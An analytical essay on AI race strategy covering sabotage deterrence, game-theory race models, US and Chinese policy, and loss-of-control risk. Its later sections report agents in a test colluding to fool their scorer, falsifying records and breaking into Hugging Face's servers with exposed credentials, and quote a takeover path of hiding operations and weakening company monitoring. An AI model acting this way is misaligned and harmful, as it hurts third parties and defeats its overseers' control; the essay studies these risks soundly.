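He doubts that an intelligence recursion meets them. It would come so late that little time might separate permitted work, such as AI that writes software on its own, from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival could also approach the line through many small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. AI companies cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a model better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Models can also improve considerably after training when people give them better tools.

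This objection has grown stronger since 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the word "recursion" only for fully autonomous research, not for research in which AI assists people. AI now does much of the work of building its successors, under varying amounts of supervision, so the difference has become a matter of degree.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an ambiguous red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but would probably send more jets if it knew that none would be shot down.

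In both of these examples, the forbidden act, such as bringing down a power grid, is conspicuous and has no innocent purpose. Companies, however, train better models all the time and make money from them. A vague threat against something so common could deter a rival from useful work, but more likely the rival would come to ignore it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes more transparency as the solution, and argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it needs the inspections to detect them. It could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival agreed to inspections, but this would be blackmail, and he knows of no precedent. He would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips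 or their concentration in large data centres. Other countries can see these more easily, but such a line would also delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether sabotage works

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects, not stop them. Developers monitor training closely and save copies as they go, so they can often restore one from before the damage. He estimates that even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Even missile strikes had not halted AI development in any game he had come across.

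Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could physically attack hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Sabotaging software may be more promising, because the companies are still easy to break into. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a cybersecurity startup, got into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts, and left a harmless proposed change to the company's code as proof. An intelligence service could presumably do more, although getting in once is very different from crippling a project for years. Delaney suggests that a state might also claim, truthfully or not, to have tampered with a rival's model. The rival might then be afraid to trust the model with its weapons.

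Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a different objection in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat and stops or defies the threat and is sabotaged. If those outcomes are about equally bad, it might as well continue the project.

Suppose that dominance is worth 10 to a state, stopping voluntarily is worth 0, and being sabotaged costs 1 in wasted investment and damaged equipment. If *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, defying the threat has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *s*) − *s*. The state therefore does better by defying the threat unless *s* is above about 91%, and few people would claim that sabotage is that reliable.

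There are two ways to lower that figure. The first is for the rival to stop too. If this is worth 4 to the state, sabotage has to work only 55% of the time, so the threat is much more effective as part of a bargain. The second is to threaten wider harm. If the state loses 40 instead of 1 when it defies the threat and fails, a 20% chance that sabotage works is enough to deter it. But as Abecassis observes, this turns MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a greater danger of war.

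Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods if its opponents threatened the riskiest ones most severely. If it carried on, others would have clear evidence of its intentions and could consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is a weaker claim than the word "assured" in the idea's name suggests, because these attacks cannot guarantee a malfunction.

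### Keeping retaliation limited

An attack on an AI project could provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. In the bargaining model, a state that could gain only a two-year delay by sabotage should accept almost no risk of nuclear war.

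American companies are also building data centres in other countries, where an attack might seem less provocative than one in the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries as they spread. But an attack on one abroad would bring the host country into the dispute.

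Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase better describes the attempt to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect others to accept this as they understand what superintelligence could do, just as MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930 but later became accepted doctrine. They may be right in the long run, but in a crisis the victim decides whether an attack was limited, and today most people regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

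Starting with mild sabotage is meant to prevent misunderstandings, but the mildest attacks are the hardest to recognise. A government that mistakes sabotage for a bug will not know it has been warned. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can trace the attacks, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent no matter who is responsible. That may be true of deterrence in general, but a state that uses sabotage to make a specific demand has to make sure its rival knows who is making it.

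Fear of sabotage could also cause an attack. Arnold describes how each side might expect to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so decide to strike first. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government studies the other's projects with near paranoia.

The milder options, hacking and covert sabotage, might also stop working if AI projects became very resistant to them. According to *Against racing to AGI*, only missiles would then be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. This is why Hendrycks and his co-authors ask states not to protect their projects too well, but a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to refuse.

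### What leaders would have to believe

For MAIM to deter an American project, Chinese leaders have to believe that the project threatens them enough to justify the risks of sabotage. American leaders have to know this and care enough about the consequences to hold back. Governments often don't act even when they see a threat coming. North Korea's neighbours and the United States had many years' warning that it was trying to build nuclear weapons, and no one used force to prevent it.

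Chinese experts do take the military effects of AI seriously. Yuan (2026) reports that Chinese analysts see first-mover advantages in AI and a chance to overtake rivals "on a curve", meaning at a turning point in technology. These views give China a reason to compete, but don't by themselves suggest that it would sabotage American laboratories. According to Delaney, influential people in China are also more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that the current kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, and if they are wrong, they may notice the danger too late.

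Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in the way MAIM requires. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking described a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr largely agrees. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country dominance. He would prefer mutual promises not to attack, backed by resilience. If he is right, MAIM is mostly unnecessary. But AI research accelerated during 2026, which makes his gradual path less certain than it looked when he wrote.

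Delaney is one of the few people in this debate to give probabilities. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. The numbers are guesses, and he acknowledges that they affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. But they usefully counter the claim that MAIM is the default, and they come from someone who takes the idea seriously.

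### A project hidden in commercial data centres

Suppose a government runs its automated researchers in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. From outside, thousands of AI systems doing research look much like thousands answering questions or writing software for businesses, because they use the same chips and give off the same heat. Satellite pictures would show where the buildings were, but not what the computers were doing.

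Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of attacking data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". This danger arises partly because false alarms can outnumber correct ones when few data centres host dangerous projects. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, one of which hosts a dangerous project. Its rival's spies have a 90% chance of identifying that one and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and about five false ones, so each alarm has a 15% chance of being right. Cutting the rate of false alarms to 1% would raise that chance to 48%, which is still a poor basis for sabotage.

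Someone inside the company, or a hacker in its network, could provide much better evidence than a satellite. Security is currently weak enough to make this feasible, and inspections would help even more if both governments agreed to them. Without such access, MAIM works badly in this case. An attacker that did not know which data centre to hit would have to hit many, disrupting businesses and public services unconnected to the project. Retaliation would then be much less likely to stay limited.

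### Progress from better algorithms

Watching chips is also less useful if a country can make progress with fewer of them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. Its developers attributed much of this to better algorithms. Arnold cites a report that R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, which suggests that American intelligence had not warned them.

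A discovery might let a project do with 10,000 chips what used to take 100,000. A rival that watches only sites with more than 50,000 chips would then miss the project. Even if the rival found the site and destroyed it, the researchers would still know the method, and 10,000 chips are much easier to replace than 100,000. Sabotaging equipment would therefore become less effective at the time when it is most urgent.

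Large data centres would still matter, because a state trying to automate AI research would get further using the new method on 100,000 chips than on 10,000. The most ambitious project would therefore probably remain large enough to notice. Smaller projects would be harder to detect, which would be a problem particularly if they could get far enough ahead before anyone reacted. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the distant future, when development needs fewer computers. Arnold objects that these tools do not yet exist and might not exist until it is too late.

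Theft may be a better response than destruction. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argued that stealing a rival's model is a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Stealing an algorithm would also narrow the gap, and it does no visible damage and is less likely to start a war. But it would spread the dangerous method to a second country, and if the concern was loss of control, there would be two projects to worry about. Arnold also points out that a government cannot easily tell whether foreign spies are checking on its progress or trying to overtake it.

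### What governments have done

No government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM by early December 2026. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, which fits the nonproliferation part of the strategy, but it began doing so before the paper came out. The CNAS proposal to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres came from an outside analyst and was meant to stop China from getting AGI first, not to create a threat that would restrain both countries.

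Abecassis asks why, if states have such strong reasons to sabotage one another's AI projects, nobody has seen them threaten or carry out sabotage, apart from export controls. States may not yet regard any project as dangerous enough, or they may have acted in secret. Intelligence agencies may well have plans to disrupt foreign data centres, and some unexplained failures may have been deliberate. But a secret plan does not deter anyone because, as Schelling noted, the target of a threat has to know about it.

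## When states race and when they hold back

A government that cannot rely on sabotage to stop a rival's AI project still has to decide how fast to run its own. Going faster improves its chance of being first, but skimping on safety to save time makes an accident more likely, and the accident could harm every country. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reduces this choice to four numbers.

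### RAND's two-country model

Two countries each choose either to develop AGI cautiously or to race, which means putting speed ahead of safety. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will get AGI first.

- *A* is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first.
- *B* is its value to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a cautious country beats one that races, and is less than 0.5. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
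- *c* is the harm that each country suffers if either of them races. It covers loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and war.

Racing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That improvement is worth (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), and it costs *c*. Racing is therefore the better choice, whatever the rival does, when:

- (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

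Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so that the left-hand side is 16. The table shows what one country can expect if the shared harm is 10 or 30.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **It races and its rival is cautious** | 66 | 46 |
| **Both are cautious** | 60 | 60 |
| **Both race** | 50 | 30 |
| **It is cautious and its rival races** | 34 | 14 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by racing, whether its rival is cautious (66 instead of 60) or racing (50 instead of 34). Both therefore race and get 50, although each would get 60 if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. In the usual story, each of two suspects gains by betraying the other, but both would do better if they both stayed silent than if they both betrayed each other.

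When *c* is 30, a country with a cautious rival gets 60 by being cautious and 46 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 30 by racing too and only 14 by being cautious. This is a coordination game. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

A country unsure what its rival will do can work out how much trust it needs to justify caution. By being cautious, it always gives up 16 in lost chances of winning, and it avoids a loss of *c* only if the rival is also cautious. Caution is therefore the better choice if the chance of a cautious rival is above 16/*c*. This threshold is 53% when *c* is 30 and 10% when *c* is 160, so countries need less trust when the danger is greater.

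Countries are less tempted to race if cutting corners saves little time, or if the country that comes second still does well, for instance because the winner shares the benefits. They are more tempted if they expect the loser to be dominated. Abraham and colleagues take *B*, the value of coming second, to be positive. If it were −100, the threshold would rise from 16 to 40, and both countries would race even when *c* was 30. Believing that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage can therefore turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the belief is false.

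### Doubtful assumptions

The model assumes that the two countries agree about the danger. If one thought that *c* was 30 and the other thought it was 10, the less worried country would race. The more worried one would expect this and race as well. One sceptical government is enough to start a race, so persuading Washington of the danger would achieve little unless Beijing were also persuaded and each knew that the other was.

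The countries are also equally strong. Suppose instead that the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both are cautious. Racing alone would raise the leader's chance to 90%, while the follower could raise its chance from 20% to 40% by racing alone. With a prize gap of 80, racing is worth 8 to the leader and 16 to the follower. If *c* is 10, the leader would stay cautious but the follower would race, and the leader would then have to race to protect its lead. A comfortable lead therefore doesn't provide much safety unless the follower also has a reason to hold back.

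The assumption that there is exactly one winner makes the prize look large. If two countries got AGI within months of each other, or if it arrived gradually, *A* and *B* might be nearly equal, and countries would gain very little by racing. Abraham and colleagues also mention that coming second could be an advantage, which would completely change the incentives.

The model treats AGI as harmless if both countries are cautious. Adding a danger that remains even then would not change either country's choice, because both would face it whatever they did. But it would lower every number in the table, perhaps below zero, and in the model neither country can choose not to build AGI. Two governments could reach the model's best outcome and still cause a disaster.

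A less obvious assumption is that both countries suffer the harm *c* if either of them races, even if the cautious one wins. A country that is cautious against a racing rival therefore loses 16 without preventing any harm, which is why joint racing is always stable. This assumption makes sense if the danger is a war provoked by the race, but less sense if it is loss of control, which depends on whose AI comes first. If harm followed only when a racing country won, joint caution would be stable once *c* was above about 23. Above about 53, a country would do better to be cautious even against a racing rival, because it might win and so avoid the disaster.

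### Why the last round matters

Governments and companies often revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race that takes place in rounds. Repetition can sustain cooperation, because a country that cheats in one round may be punished in a later one. But if everyone knows which round is the last, everyone cheats in it, because no punishment can follow. The threat of punishment then fails in the round before, and so on back to the first. A race to AGI ends when AGI arrives, so any round could be the last, but nobody knows in advance which one will be.

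Suppose the two countries agree to be cautious, but will both race from then on if either cheats. With *c* at 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The example ignores any income from AI before AGI arrives. A country that cheats gains 6 if AGI arrives in that round, because it gets 66 instead of 60. If AGI does not arrive, the country loses 10, because both will now race and each can expect only 50 instead of 60.

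If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given year, cheating for a year brings an average gain of 0.6 and an average loss of 9. If the chance is 70%, the gain is 4.2 and the loss is 3. The agreement holds as long as the chance is below 62.5%. It could therefore work for years and then collapse when AGI is close, when caution is most valuable.

Verification has to catch cheating quickly as well as reliably. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year. Cheating is not worthwhile if each side can spot it within a year, but it is if detection takes three years, because there is then a 66% chance that AGI will arrive first. Faster AI progress leaves less time for verification.

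Countries also earn money from AI before anyone has AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain if caution is at least as profitable as racing in those years. If racing earns more, a long wait for AGI makes restraint more expensive, although it also gives threats more time to work. Suppose racing brings a country one extra unit of income a year. The agreement still holds if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, but it fails if the chance is 10%, because the countries would expect to forgo the extra income for ten years instead of five.

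### More competitors and more information

An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models how much safety competitors might give up. In the model, several teams each have some level of skill and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

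Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is worth half as much as the team's own success. Enmity plays the same role as the gap between *A* and *B* in the RAND model.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when a team gains as much from abandoning all safety as from going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

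| | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, more competitors make a disaster more likely, though Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own skill. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Surprisingly, information raises it, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leading team that knows its rival is close takes more risks to stay in front. In 2013 the researchers thought that real teams knew almost nothing about their own prospects, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their models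 on public benchmarks, so the safer case, in which teams know little, is less relevant.

This result from Armstrong and colleagues concerns information about skill, whereas an agreement to be cautious requires information about safety. It therefore does not necessarily count against verification, or against Kreps's hope that governments will be safer if they can follow one another's progress. A team may cut corners if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it should be less inclined to if it also learns that the rival is not cutting them. In practice, inspectors would have difficulty revealing one kind of information without the other.

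Abraham and colleagues object that the older model does not explain why countries invest in the race at all. It also leaves out war and any chance to respond to a rival's behaviour. The model is more useful for comparing situations than for estimating the risk in any one of them.

### A dilemma of trust

Besides the risk of a preventive attack, Katzke and Futerman link racing to loss of control. The decisive military advantage that supporters of a race expect would require an extremely fast leap in capability, because other countries could keep up or intervene if progress were slower. But developers would be most likely to lose control during such a leap, and an AI that could defeat any army would be the worst one to lose control of. In the RAND model, anything that raises *A* therefore also raises *c*.

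They add a risk that the other models omit. Even if the AI obeyed its owners, the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else in their own country. An American project meant to defend democracy against China might therefore end democracy in the United States. This is a serious argument for citizens and legislators, but it could be weaker for a president or company head who expects to be among the few in charge.

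Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game. Each state prefers joint restraint and will race only if it thinks the other will. Their own example shows that this preference may not be enough to prevent a race. In it, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back, which they consider just as bad. They will build it, despite the threat to humanity, unless something persuades them that the chance of China building one is below 10%.

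A 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how high the risk of catastrophe has to be before restraint becomes stable. If winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe costs *D* and the alternative is that nobody builds superintelligence, the risk has to be above:

- *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal. The harm from losing the race does not appear in the formula, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped. That harm matters a lot in the RAND model, because two cautious countries are still competing to be first. An agreement to stop would therefore remove the fear of losing, which would remain under an agreement to slow down.

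Fear of losing would still affect how much each side had to trust the other. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the value of winning (*W*) is 1, the harm from catastrophe (*D*) is 9, and each country is equally likely to win if both build. If the harm from losing is 1, a country should stop when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will stop too. If the harm is 10, it has to be 81% sure. The value of *W* is also debatable. One reader of the essay pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

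The least hopeful of these analyses is another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which models a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage will restrain both sides, but in this game the two countries fail to hold back and sabotage each other. Adding wonder weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repetition makes the competition worse, although repetition can help in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and loss of control.

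Nobody can measure the danger or the prize, so these models do not settle whether states will race. They do suggest which beliefs to look for in what governments say and do.

### Arms race or competition to adopt

In a January strategy memo, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, refers to an "AI arms race" in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). It wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and is creating a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. It also tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. When Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, launched the strategy, he said that adversaries were "running a wartime arms race", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

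One sentence in the memo closely resembles the RAND inequality: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend.) But the memo is about putting AI into the armed forces, and mentions neither AGI nor China. Its projects include new tactics for drone swarms and AI tools for three million staff. A government could accept imperfect alignment in a chatbot that drafts battle plans and still want strict limits on superintelligence.

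Paul Scharre of CNAS, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, he said scholars use it for unusually high military spending driven by a rivalry between two countries. AI made up about 1% of the American defence budget, according to an estimate that was already a couple of years old. Scharre sees an "adoption competition" instead, and he thought the lead of American AI companies mattered little to soldiers. If American laboratories are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the US military is five or ten years behind the laboratories, the advantage will go to whichever military is better at adopting what is available.

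FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the memo similarly. It argues that the Pentagon is mainly concerned with how quickly a promising tool moves from experiment to trusted use, and that China's military effort is also better understood as a contest to adopt such tools.

If so, hurrying can be counterproductive. Scharre (2026) welcomed the memo's emphasis on speed but said that the real obstacles were bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture, not concerns about ethics. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online military journal, the 30-day rule leaves too little time to find out how a model fails, so soldiers will learn not to trust the model and will work around it. The Nation predicts that the same haste will produce flawed weapons and speed up an arms race.

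Scharre's description fits the armed forces well, but military budgets are a poor measure of a race to superintelligence because private companies are paying for it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the announced AI spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026. If superintelligence would have the military effects that Aschenbrenner expects, that spending amounts to a military build-up. Scharre also worries about what he calls an arms race in speed, in which each military lets machines make more decisions because its rival's machines react faster than people can. Such a race could happen even with ordinary military budgets.

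The choice of term affects how likely restraint looks. In a competition to adopt AI, neither side wins for good, cheating can always be punished later, and a side that falls behind can usually catch up. The prisoner's dilemma therefore describes a final sprint to superintelligence better than it describes what the Pentagon is doing now. Calling both an arms race could lead officials to treat an ordinary competition as a last chance.

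### Whether China is racing to AGI

Analysts disagree about how much the Chinese government wants AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI. Brookings similarly describes Chinese companies as "playing a different game", although they too are rushing to build world-class models.

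Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, by contrast, traces AGI programmes in Beijing and several provinces back to 2020, and argues that the Communist Party sees frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as reinforcing each other. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI initiatives in the city that expose AI to practical problems, in the belief that this is a route to general intelligence. If these accounts are right, China's enthusiasm for adoption doesn't show that it lacks interest in AGI.

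China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, supports either reading. It contains half a sentence on AGI, translated in the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), this is the first major national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on the post replied that the Chinese phrase has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may just mean "general-purpose AI". Others gave the line more weight because officials' promotions usually depend on five-year plans. The newsletter article *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls the mention notable but concludes from its brief, careful wording that the government is probably still focused on nearer-term uses.

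According to CNAS, whose summary is the most convincing, AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley. That should make American leaders more confident that China would match their restraint, and in a coordination game that confidence could be decisive. But a government can be uninterested in AGI and still let its companies skimp on safety, which counts as racing in the RAND model. Chinese leaders could also change their priorities quickly if they believed the United States was about to gain a permanent lead.

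Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel would at least let each government learn how dangerous the other thinks a race would be.

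## Threats that deterrence does not reach: loss of control and small groups

Some of the harm a race to AGI might cause would come from neither government. An AI system might escape its builder's control, or a few people might use AI to make weapons that previously only states could make. Deterrence by punishment requires an identifiable adversary that has something to lose and can choose to hold back. Governments usually meet these conditions. A terrorist group may meet only some of them, and an uncontrolled AI system may meet none.

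### When the builder loses control

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The argument that this would make winning the race worthless has three premises:

1. When someone first builds a superintelligence, nobody will know how to control one reliably.
2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would do enormous harm, and people could not stop it.
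3. The harm would not stay in the country that built it.

If all three are true, the winner suffers along with everyone else, and its weapons do not protect anyone. A government could threaten to punish a rival whose AI escaped, but the threat would achieve little, because a rival that thinks its AI is safe does not expect to be punished, and one that thinks its AI is dangerous already has a reason to stop. Bombing the rival afterwards would not bring the AI back under control, particularly if it had copied itself to other countries.

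The premise about control is the most disputed. AI that speeds up other research could also speed up research on how to control it. Developers might therefore fail to control a superintelligence built in a hurry but succeed with one built a few years later. In that case, the argument supports delaying superintelligence rather than giving up on it.

Another reply is that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be someone careful. Whether this justifies racing depends on how much hurrying raises the careful country's own risk. Suppose a careful country has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a careless rival has a 40% chance, and each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is 25%. If the careful country speeds up, it might raise its chance of finishing first to 80%. But if hurrying doubles its own risk to 20%, the overall risk is 24%,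 only slightly lower than before. If its own risk rises to 25%, the overall risk is 28%, higher than if it had not hurried. Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks competition is already making AI companies cut corners, which suggests that a careful leader would find it hard to stay careful.

The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when somebody wins. A careless rival that finished second could still lose control of its own superintelligence a few months later, so the leader would have to stop it or protect everyone from its mistakes. Each government may also believe that it is the careful one. In *The Singleton Paradox*, published in a US Marine Corps University journal, Zweibelson (2023) warned of a catastrophic war between those who already had a superintelligence running their affairs and those still trying to build one.

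### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each AI agent, a copy of a model working by itself through a long series of steps, had to use a particular software weakness to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that many of the agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could retrieve the flag through the specified weakness. On 8 July one of these agents set up a message board in a software store that all the agents could reach. About 1,200 agents used it to post more than 70,000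 messages and files in less than a week.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI had not set up the automatic scorer to read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, but the agents expected it to, so they started large joint projects to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information.

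The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, grew out of these projects. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, most of them looking for clues about how the scorer worked rather than for answers. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of those active on the board at the time quickly joined in. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

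OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues attributed about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, though OpenAI had switched off the model's filters against hacking for the tests.

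### What the incident implies about superintelligence

The break-in is good evidence that a leading company such as OpenAI can fail to contain its AI agents without noticing, even when the agents are far short of superintelligence. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

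It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would try to seize power. The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, but the falsified entries that the investigators noticed were small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a short summary of the full report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour.

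The investigators also had far more text than they could read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it had misled them. Governments that want to monitor AI projects may have the same difficulty.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She felt that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the possible takeover she described, agents would first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, then weaken the company's monitoring and bring in newer models. They would gain control as the company, and later governments and armies, handed over more of their work. In August she thought agents would probably be capable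 of the first step within six months. A reader replied that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, since the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers either way, so the reader's distinction made no difference to the company. It matters more for predicting what a superintelligence would do. A system whose only goal is to pass a test may stop when the test ends, while one with lasting goals would have reason to keep going. The incident therefore supports the premise that developers may lose control, but does not show how much harm would follow.

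### Deterring or bargaining with a superintelligence

Threats might work on an AI system if it met the conditions Schelling set out for people. Being shut down or retrained would have to frustrate its aims. People would have to know those aims and be able to carry out their threats while the system tried to stop them. The system would also have to expect better treatment if it held back.

The ExploitGym agents faced a threat of this kind, because their instructions said they would fail if they used any method except the specified one. The threat mainly led them to work on defeating the scorer. Agents that had already seen a flag expected to fail anyway, and other agents recruited them for risky experiments on the grounds that they had nothing left to lose. Since some agents were willing to sacrifice their own runs for the group, a threat against any one of them would have had little effect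 on the rest. But this was a hard test of deterrence, because an agent with an impossible task would fail even if it obeyed the rules.

A bargain would offer the system something in return for not trying to take control. Suppose it values taking control at 1 and being shut down after a failed attempt at 0. If people offer it something worth 0.3, such as computing time for its own purposes, it should accept as long as it thinks an attempt has less than a 30% chance of success. But if it expects that chance to reach 90% next year, it can accept now and break the agreement later. This is the commitment problem again, with the AI as the rising state. People might also break the agreement, since a developer that learned of the system's aims could remove them by retraining it.

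Bargaining therefore looks more promising with AI that is still too weak to take control. Even then, each side would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. The investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning, but a superintelligence might not write its reasoning down or might disguise it.

All theories of war come from human minds, and Zweibelson thinks a superintelligence might develop ideas about conflict that people could not follow. If so, nobody could tell which threats would matter to it. This is speculation, and he thought in 2023 that such systems were probably decades away. But even if people understood a superintelligence perfectly, it would have no reason to fear a threat it could stop them from carrying out.

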